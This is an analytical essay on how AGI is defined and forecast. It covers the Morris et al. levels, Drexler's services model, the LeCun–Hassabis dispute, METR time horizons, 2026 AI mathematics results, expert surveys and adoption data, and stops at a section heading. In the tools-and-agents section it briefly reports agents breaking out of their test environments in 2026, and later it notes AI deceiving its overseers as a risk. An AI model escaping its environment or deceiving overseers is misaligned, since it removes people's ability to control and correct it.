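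This ladder has no line between narrow and general. Every programmable computer is more general than a machine built for one calculation, and a language model is more general still. AGI might be a rung where AI does any task as soon as someone asks, so nobody has to develop applications. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that climbing the ladder will remove that work in most fields. They argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AI's capabilities can be general, but people will mostly have to make it useful one field at a time.

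Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain the odd reception of o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, and Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, called it a "jagged AGI". Others saw it as a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that people had different uses in mind. o3 was decent at comparing products for a shopper, where a mistake costs little, but nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel, where a mistake can be expensive. Their guess is plausible, though they offer no data for it.

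The ladder is useful for thinking about how much work remains between a model and a product. It is less useful than the grid for finding out how well a model performs, because a system could be very easy to instruct and still give bad answers.

"General" also has a different meaning in economics. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, although it isn't intelligent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that to change a whole society, a general technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions. Someone can therefore call AI a general-purpose technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, without thinking that AGI is near.

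### Tools and agents

Whether an AI system is narrow or general is separate from whether it is a tool or an agent, a system that pursues goals by itself. A car that drove itself everywhere would be narrow and need no driver, while a chatbot that summarises documents is general and does nothing until someone asks. People often assume, however, that narrow AI is a tool and general AI is an agent.

Morris and colleagues therefore put autonomy on a separate scale:

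0. No AI: a person does everything.
1. Tool: a person is fully in control and hands over minor parts of the task, such as checking grammar.
2. Consultant: the AI does something substantial, such as summarising documents, but only on request.
3. Collaborator: the person and the AI work as equals, as when a chess player trains with a program.
4. Expert: the AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does parts of the task.
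5. Agent: the AI works fully autonomously.

More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers and users choose which level to use. In 2023, Morris and colleagues wrote that no system had reached the agent level, and that reaching it would probably take a general AI at the "virtuoso" level or above, meaning one that outperforms at least 99 percent of skilled adults at most mental tasks. AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, though nobody has shown that these agents meet that standard. Morris and colleagues also assumed that a true agent would know when to consult a human. The agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 do not seem to fit that assumption.

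Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is what people let it do. They criticise Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for mixing the two in his definition of "powerful AI". His definition includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and giving directions to humans, which are forms of power because they require somebody's permission.

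"AI is a tool" can be a description or a recommendation. The description is already partly false in 2026, since some AI systems act as agents. Following the recommendation depends on people being able and willing to keep capable AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will have strong reasons to supervise their AI, and that regulation can add to those reasons. People who think AGI is near fear that companies will compete by supervising less, and that very capable AI will be hard to restrain. More evidence of what AI can do would not by itself settle this disagreement.

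### Broad ability without a general agent

Even AI that could do everything need not be a single system. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a large collection of specialised AI services could together do whatever people expect of AGI. His argument starts from AI research itself:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, step by step.
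2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will automate and speed up AI research too.

The collection of AI services would include some that build new services, so if someone wanted help with a task that no existing system could do, other systems would develop one that could. No step requires a single system that does everything, or one that rewrites itself.

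Drexler's best example is translation. A translator benefits from knowing about philosophy, chemistry, history and much else, so the ideal translation program might draw on more knowledge than any person has. Despite this broad knowledge, its task would be narrow. It would turn one text into another and then stop, without making plans for the future.

If Drexler is right, "these are only specialised tools" is a poor answer to the *AI 2027* team, because a collection of such tools might be able to do all of AI research. The team and Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree about what happens once AI can do that. Drexler did not think a world of such tools would be safe, either, since people could use them to cause harm or to build dangerous agents.

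The proposal was only moderately accurate as a forecast of what companies would build. A month after the report, OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model whose successors could translate, summarise and write software without a separate system for each task. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems. He also said language models had weakened his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complicated, though he still saw no persuasive case for building powerful agents of that kind.

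Developers adapt general models to particular jobs, and, as Musser notes, the models use other software for tasks they do poorly. The result is somewhere between Drexler's collection and a single general mind. Someone who asks whether such a system is AGI may first have to say whether they mean the language model alone or the model and everything it can use.

### Is anyone's intelligence general?

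LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence even for people. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said on a podcast in December 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. One of his examples was chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to search through many possible lines of play.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can work out anything computable given enough time and memory. He also found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

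LeCun and three co-authors answered in February with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Some arithmetic supports them. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. There are 2<sup>1,024</sup>, or about 10<sup>308</sup>, possible rules that assign a yes or a no to each set. The observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so no brain or computer could learn more than a tiny share of these rules.

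But almost all of the rules are random lists that nobody would want to learn, so this is little evidence of how many useful problems people can handle. The same objection applies to their argument from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows, roughly, that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. The problems that people and companies care about are a small and far from random selection of these.

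By Chalmers's test, much of this exchange is not a real dispute. Once the word "general" is removed, LeCun and Hassabis agree that people can learn a remarkable range of skills, that they can't learn everything, and that computers are better at chess. Their views on current AI were also close. At Davos in January 2026, both said in separate remarks that today's large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI.

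A real disagreement about research strategy remains. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that with limited resources, a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will do better at them, as specialists often do in nature and in markets. Language models fit this argument poorly, because training a model broadly first has turned out to be a good way to specialize it. With some further training or just the right instructions, one broad model now does jobs that used to need separate programs.

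Their own proposed goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is also very ambitious. Such a system would be able to learn to outdo humans at anything important that humans do, and would also do useful things that humans can't. This is more than most definitions of AGI require, so LeCun's view that general intelligence doesn't exist is no reason to expect that AI will never be that capable. He also calls predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", but that is a separate claim about timing and needs its own evidence.

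### Three arguments that don't work

Calling a language model narrow because it only predicts the next word confuses how it learned with what it can do. Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook is easier for a system that has learned some chemistry, and Drexler's ideal translator would likewise need broad knowledge for a single task. Developers also train language models in other ways after the initial training on next-word prediction. A better argument would name an ability that no system can get from predicting text, as LeCun has tried to do with his claims about the physical world. Researchers could then test whether models have that ability.

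Agüera y Arcas's reverse argument, that a model that predicts words well must be general, is also limited. It gives reason to expect that the model will learn something about many subjects, but not that it will learn enough to be useful in any of them.

What counts as easy depends on the kind of mind, which complicates the argument that an AI isn't general because it fails at something easy. Chess has long been easier for computers than walking across a room, and the reverse is true for people. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is bad at chess compared with computers. If failing at one task that another kind of mind finds easy ruled out generality, people wouldn't be general either. LeCun accepts that conclusion, but most people who use the argument presumably don't.

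Morris and colleagues seem undecided about this argument. They write that to show an AI has not reached a given level of AGI, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the AI can't. But they also think a system could reach that level without doing everything, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. The two statements are consistent only if it takes numerous or serious failures to rule a system out.

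Some failures are much more serious than others. Miscounting the letters in a word may affect little else, but being unable to learn from experience affects almost every job that lasts longer than a day. Narayanan and Kapoor described this inability as an unsolved problem in 2025. A critic who wants to show that AI isn't general should look for failures like this.

An AI that can do many tasks isn't necessarily close to AGI, because a long list of tasks shows breadth but not skill. Morris and colleagues made this objection to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had arrived by 2023. They argued that if a model can do mathematics but can't do it reliably, its generality isn't good enough yet. The number of tasks an AI can do is also a poor measure of how much work remains, since one that does 90 of 100 tasks may be nearly finished or may have the ten hardest left.

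A system can also have many abilities because its developers trained it on many tasks, which doesn't show that it can learn new ones. Testing whether a chatbot that knows 50 languages can learn another from a grammar book would reveal more about how it will cope with a new job than counting the languages it already knows. Morris and colleagues consider learning new skills essential because nobody can prepare a system for every use in advance. They add that once an AI can learn new skills, progress to the next level may speed up. AGI could therefore be close, but a list of current skills is weak evidence that it is.

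### Moving the goalposts

When a machine does something that seemed to need intelligence, AI researchers often decide that the task didn't need it after all. Musser describes researchers redrawing the line between machine and human after programs won at chess and Go, and again after the rise of chatbots. AI companies now try to erase that line instead.

Some of the redrawing was reasonable. Before Deep Blue, it was plausible that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won without it, so chess was a worse test of broad intelligence than people had thought. The Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its written conversation from a human's, turned out to have a similar problem. By 2023 language models could pass some versions, and Morris and colleagues concluded that the test often shows how easy people are to fool.

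Changing a test is more suspect if the only reason is that a machine has passed it. Critics can guard against this suspicion by saying beforehand what a pass would show. ARC Prize partly did this by treating its puzzles as only a partial test of AGI. Companies should do the same before they announce AGI.

Using several levels helps a little. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the grid as harder to manipulate than a single yes-or-no threshold, because it has no single cutoff to move. But there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or choosing the tests, and the researchers who designed the grid work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies competing to reach the highest level.

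### How the wording changes the date

The way a question describes advanced AI can shift a forecast by decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave that an even chance by 2116.

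The forecast for when machines could do every occupation was 69 years later than the forecast for every task. The two forecasts seem inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap.

People may think that a job is more than the sum of its tasks, or "every occupation" may make them think of surgeons and teachers while "every task" makes them think of things computers already do. Researchers who got the occupation question also answered several others about particular jobs first, which may have made full automation seem harder. Whatever the cause, it would be unwise to quote either date without the wording of its question.

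A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks leading AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters about the future of AI, and also surveys the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel answered a question about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to meet three conditions:

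- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this a demanding standard, since a single occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay AGI. The forecasters also had to predict when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which could be some time after it was first built.

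The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. If it did happen by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

It is easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly

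80% × 50% = 40%

and the even-chance date moves to the late 2050s. This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. The institute's own summary loosens the wording as well. A footnote describes the question as being about AI that beats "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which is not quite the definition above.

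The panel also forecast where AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies' effects on society, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. This question didn't mention AGI. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8 (which includes electricity), 24 percent to level 9 (which includes agriculture) and 11 percent to level 10 (which includes the rise of humans). That makes a 70 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040. The same experts' answers about AGI imply only about a 20 percent chance that it will exist by 2039. Most of the impact they expect by 2040 therefore doesn't depend on AGI as the panel defines it.

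An earlier, less successful question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked the panel what share of its members would eventually pick each as the best match. Critics objected that even the slow scenario was optimistic. In it, AI could plan and book a week-long family holiday and do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panelists who expected less progress had no scenario to choose.

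One of the researchers replied that "best match" included slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply is a fair defence of the question, but it also shows how differently people can read the same description of AI.

The critics' other objection was harder to answer. The institute had reported a "23 percent chance" of rapid progress, but experts had actually predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose that scenario. Suppose a forecaster is 51 percent sure that progress will be so fast that everyone picks "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. The question didn't make clear whether they should answer 51 percent, the average of the possible shares, or 100 percent, the likeliest share. The institute corrected its report in December 2025, and it now describes the 23 percent as a predicted share of the panel.

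### Preparing for a threshold or managing many uses

If AGI is a threshold the world will cross on a particular date, governments need to be ready by then, and it may be worth building new institutions in advance. If AI is instead a collection of increasingly capable systems with many uses, much of the work belongs to those who already regulate medicines, cars, banks and schools. According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark can rely more on adapting its existing rules if AI is "normal", but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional.

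Narayanan and Kapoor think the threshold view relies too much on a comparison with nuclear weapons. The first atomic bomb clearly worked, and it soon changed world politics. They expect AGI to be neither obvious nor sudden, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give governments no reason to do anything in particular. They want governments instead to help people use AI safely and productively, and to invest in resilience, the ability to adapt to harms that nobody predicted. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, concludes from their argument that new safety laws aimed at AGI would be premature and would probably solve the wrong problems.

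That advice is risky if there is a threshold and things move fast once AI crosses it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They say they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that makes better AI, and that an early warning system for it is important. So they do want someone to watch for one threshold, but they don't think it is the same as AGI, since either could come without the other.

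Morris and colleagues take a middle position, in which the risks differ by level. They expect large-scale job losses at the "expert" level of AGI and the most extreme dangers, such as AI deceiving the people in charge of it, at the two levels above. They expect most of the harm from narrow AI, and from general AI below "expert", to come from people misusing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, also works in stages, with stricter precautions for models with more dangerous capabilities.

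Such rules let governments act without first deciding whether a model is AGI. Morris and colleagues warn, for example, that an AI might become very good at chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning. A government could easily miss this if it waited for AGI or left each use of AI to a different regulator.

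## Which facts about what AI can do does each side accept?

The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor give governments different advice, but in 2025 they expected much the same from AI over the next few years. Their joint essay in Asterisk, which grew out of the July workshop at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, lists these shared expectations among others:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system might match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated.
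- At the end of 2029, AI might still fail at simple real-world tasks, such as filing a tax return or booking that flight to Paris.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently.
- Until strong AGI arrived, AI would mostly be a tool and couldn't work alone for long periods.

A person can reasonably expect AI to get superhuman exam results and still get some flight bookings badly wrong, because an average score can hide rare, serious failures, such as sending someone who asked for Paris to London.

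### What a benchmark score is worth

Narayanan and Kapoor think most benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability people take them to measure. SWE-bench, for example, gives an AI real bug reports from software projects and runs automatic tests on its repairs. A software engineer also has to find out what customers want, decide what is worth building and deal with the consequences of earlier decisions, so an AI could be superhuman at SWE-bench and still be unable to replace the engineer.

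The *AI 2027* team agrees that there is an important gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller, at least for some tests, such as RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering problems) and HCAST (a wider set of software tasks). The team regards results on these tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. So the two sides can accept the same score and draw different conclusions from it.

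Some evidence from 2026 favours Narayanan and Kapoor. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so the highest benchmark scores did not guarantee adequate office work.

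The *AI 2027* team's claim is specifically about AI research, though, and a small experiment in that field had a better result. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers asked every participant to speed up the same program for training a model. They randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active human work. Participants using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

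This is some reason to think that progress on benchmarks carries over to useful work in AI development. But the study was a pilot, and making a program faster is itself rather like a benchmark, because anyone can time the result. The study also compared one AI with another, so it doesn't show how much faster people worked with either AI than they would have without one.

### ARC-AGI-3 from 1 percent to 100

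The five authors from the two camps thought that even tests with "AGI" in the name, including ARC-AGI-3, might be saturated by 2027 or 2028. They were right to expect fast progress. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its game-like environments, but leading models scored under 1 percent. In September, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported a score of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra at its launch. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100 percent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

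The perfect score came from a harness, the software that connects a model to a test, adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. A harness can affect what the model remembers and how it plans, so the lower score is probably the better measure of what the model can do by itself, while the higher one is better evidence of what a company could build with it. Even the lower score is a very large improvement in eight months.

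The score is weak evidence for either camp against the other, because both had said in advance that something like it could happen. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued, before seeing the score, that saturating a benchmark would not make the corresponding work easy to automate.

### Has AI discovered anything independently?

The shared prediction about scientific discovery looks worse, at least if mathematics counts as science. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts six months of AI results in mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. A month later, it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November,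 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

Hardly anyone expected the last of these so soon. In August, Claude had made progress on a related problem, but Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Williams, superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

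The proof is correct. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians ran it through several checking programs within a day and confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software.

It is less clear whether AI did this "independently." Alpöge says he steered the work, starting with an easier case and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." That sounds like a collaboration in which the AI did more and more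 of the work.

Navier-Stokes is harder to judge because people dispute where the approach came from. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Willison recounts that they then learned OpenAI had a team using a similar approach.

The less famous result from August is a better example of independence. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain points, called the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of them do, and Claude raised the proven share to 67.2 percent. Jared Sumner, who ran the session, is not a mathematician. He asked Claude to make a genuine attempt at the hypothesis and then mostly sent it encouragement, according to the software company MindStudio. Claude drew on decades of earlier research, as any mathematician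 would.

So if "independently" means that nobody supplied mathematical ideas along the way, AI made an independent discovery in August 2026, more than two years before the date in the joint essay. A stricter standard would also require the AI to choose a question worth answering. These results don't meet that standard, because people had posed all of the problems. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that a colleague had suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, who disproved it in July with Claude Fable 5.

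A third standard is understanding. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to give people insight, which 17 million lines of code don't. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard making a similar point, that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Whether to call the code a proof is largely a verbal dispute, because everyone involved could agree that it establishes the theorem and that nobody yet understands how. The lack of understanding is a loss for mathematics, but it doesn't show that the AI was less capable.

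The prediction that AI could not work alone for long periods also looks doubtful. In August, a team of Claude agents, working largely on its own, wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean over eleven days. Anthropic reports that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Because Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, the run is stronger evidence that AI can work for long periods than that it can do original work.

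Both sides signed these predictions, so the misses count against both. The misses probably count more against Narayanan and Kapoor, because people who gave strong AGI a good chance of arriving by the early 2030s must have thought early signs of it more likely than those two did. But nobody gave a probability for "independently discover new science", so it's hard to say how much more.

People also disagree about what the mathematics shows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks this could be right, but that an AI able to prove the hardest theorems might also struggle with tasks far from abstract fields like mathematics and programming, such as planning a wedding.

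### How METR measures progress

The most influential attempt to measure AI progress in ordinary units is METR's time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it has an even chance of completing, where "length" means how long a human expert would take. How long the AI takes is irrelevant, and it is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

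1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
2. The AI attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50 percent.

In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>b</sup>)

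where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance is one half.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR's latest update, from November 2026, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

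These numbers are consistent with each other. A 40-hour week is about 22 times as long as 110 minutes, and OpenAI released Astra less than 17 months after o3, which gives a doubling time of about 3.7 months. METR changed its set of tasks in between, so this is only a rough check.

The pace has surprised even people who measure it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that this guess seemed much too conservative by March. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though there were so few long tasks to test it on that the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours.

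The near camp uses the trend to forecast AGI. The AI Futures Project called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). If a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours around May 2028. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, says growth of about tenfold a year suggests AGI within about three years. It also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies run out of room to shift more of their computing power to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but there was no sign of a slowdown by November.

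People who think AGI is far can accept all of these measurements. They object that the tasks come from RE-Bench, HCAST and similar sets, which are mostly about software and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. If these tests have poor construct validity (they don't accurately measure the ability they are meant to measure), a longer time horizon on them is a poor guide to when AI will replace engineers, let alone nurses or lawyers.

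METR itself warns against several of the same mistakes. An AI with an 8-hour horizon can't do everything an experienced employee does in a day. METR compares its results to the work of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It also notes that AI does worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

Length is also only one part of difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over 2 hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Much of the uncertainty in the "50 percent" figure is therefore about which of these groups a task falls into, and the chance of success is not 50 percent on every task.

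The kind of work affects the horizon even more. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

### What AI still does badly

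Reliability is the far camp's most persistent concern, and the formula helps explain why. If b is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete 80 percent of 10-hour tasks, but it would complete 99 percent only if the tasks were about 24 minutes long. METR hasn't measured horizons at 99 percent, because that would take many more tasks and very short ones, so the second figure is only an illustration. It shows how a model that can sometimes complete a week's work could still be risky to rely on for a half-hour task.

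Booking a flight is the kind of screen work on which METR found much shorter horizons than on software. METR measured that 40- to 100-fold gap on older models, and it may well have narrowed. If it were still that large, a 40-hour horizon for software would mean a horizon of 24 to 60 minutes for screen work, and the same formula would give a 60 to 80 percent chance of completing a 15-minute booking. An AI could therefore be superhuman at programming and still unreliable at booking flights.

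Rare errors also add up. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't correct itself will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time. In Lean, a mistake does little harm because the checker rejects it and the AI can try again, so a proof can be 17 million lines long and contain no errors. A travel website, by contrast, will accept a booking for the wrong city. The results in mathematics are therefore excellent evidence of what AI can do when something catches its mistakes, but much weaker evidence of what it can do without such a check.

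Judgment is a related weakness, because it often can't be checked quickly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Similarly, OpenAI found in its own data that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

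Learning on the job has improved least clearly. METR's comparison with a new hire is flattering to AI in one respect, because a new hire knows much more about the company after six months, while Astra loses most of what it learns when a session ends, apart from any notes it keeps. This mattered less in the Fermat project, because the agents kept every theorem they proved in a shared library that other agents could use. Much of what an employee learns, such as which customer needs a phone call instead of an email, is harder to write down and can't be verified automatically.

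The near camp has two replies. The first is that these weaknesses are shrinking. METR rated the tests that models designed a year ago "clearly below the bar", and rates those designed by newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is an improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the tests was useful, unless a test can meet the bar without being useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so it would be unwise to extrapolate from two ratings.

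The other reply is that AI doesn't need to book flights to automate AI research. Much of that research has results a computer can measure, such as how fast a program runs or how well a model predicts text. Williams notes that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models better. This reply seems stronger, because it would hold even if AI's other weaknesses lasted for years. Its weak point is that researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and they may not find out for months that they chose badly.

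For now, METR's judgment falls between the two camps. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR later saw much more of what happens inside Anthropic, but neither camp can check most of what it found there. The company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who had that evidence, remained quite uncertain about how to interpret it.

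## Is AI being adopted quickly or slowly?

Surveys of how many people and businesses use AI are public, unlike much of what METR saw inside Anthropic, but the two camps still disagree about how fast AI is spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor call the debate "surreal" because each side seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation as more data come out.

### From a new method to a changed workplace

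Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay match each stage with an example, some things that slow it down and a way to measure it:

| Stage | Example | What slows it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers herd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
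| Product | A code editor with AI built in | Making a capable model reliable | Studies of how much the product helps people |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning to use it, worries about safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms | Economic statistics |

Deployment, which means making a capability available in a product, happens in the second stage. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into regular and productive use, happens in the last two. OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many of them use it, for how long and for what. The last stage can stall for decades. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

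They accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it makes diffusion feel much faster than it is. People who got the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper, whereas people who hear about a new AI feature today have to decide at once whether to use it.

### Three numbers from 2025

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that almost a year after the release of "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. The number seems to come from a Sam Altman post quoted in Willison (2025), where it applies only to free users. Among subscribers to the paid Plus plan, the share was 7 percent. After GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, the shares rose within days to 7 percent for free users and 24 percent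 for Plus subscribers.

The example supports their point that people don't always use what they have access to, but it also shows that use can rise very quickly when the obstacle is a menu that few people open. OpenAI could fix that product flaw without waiting for anyone's habits to change. Getting an answer from a better model is still a much smaller change than reorganising one's work around it.

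Their second example is a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, much faster than Instagram, Spotify and Netflix. They object that social networks are of little use until a user's friends join, that Spotify was invitation-only at first, and that Netflix required a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to have changed how they work. A year later, ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users.

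The slowdown didn't last, though the objections to the chart are good. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT had just under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 and nearly 800 million later that year. Doubling every year is slower growth than in the first two months, but it is still fast for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

In a third example, the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but this includes using software to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 percent said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

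### The near camp's answer

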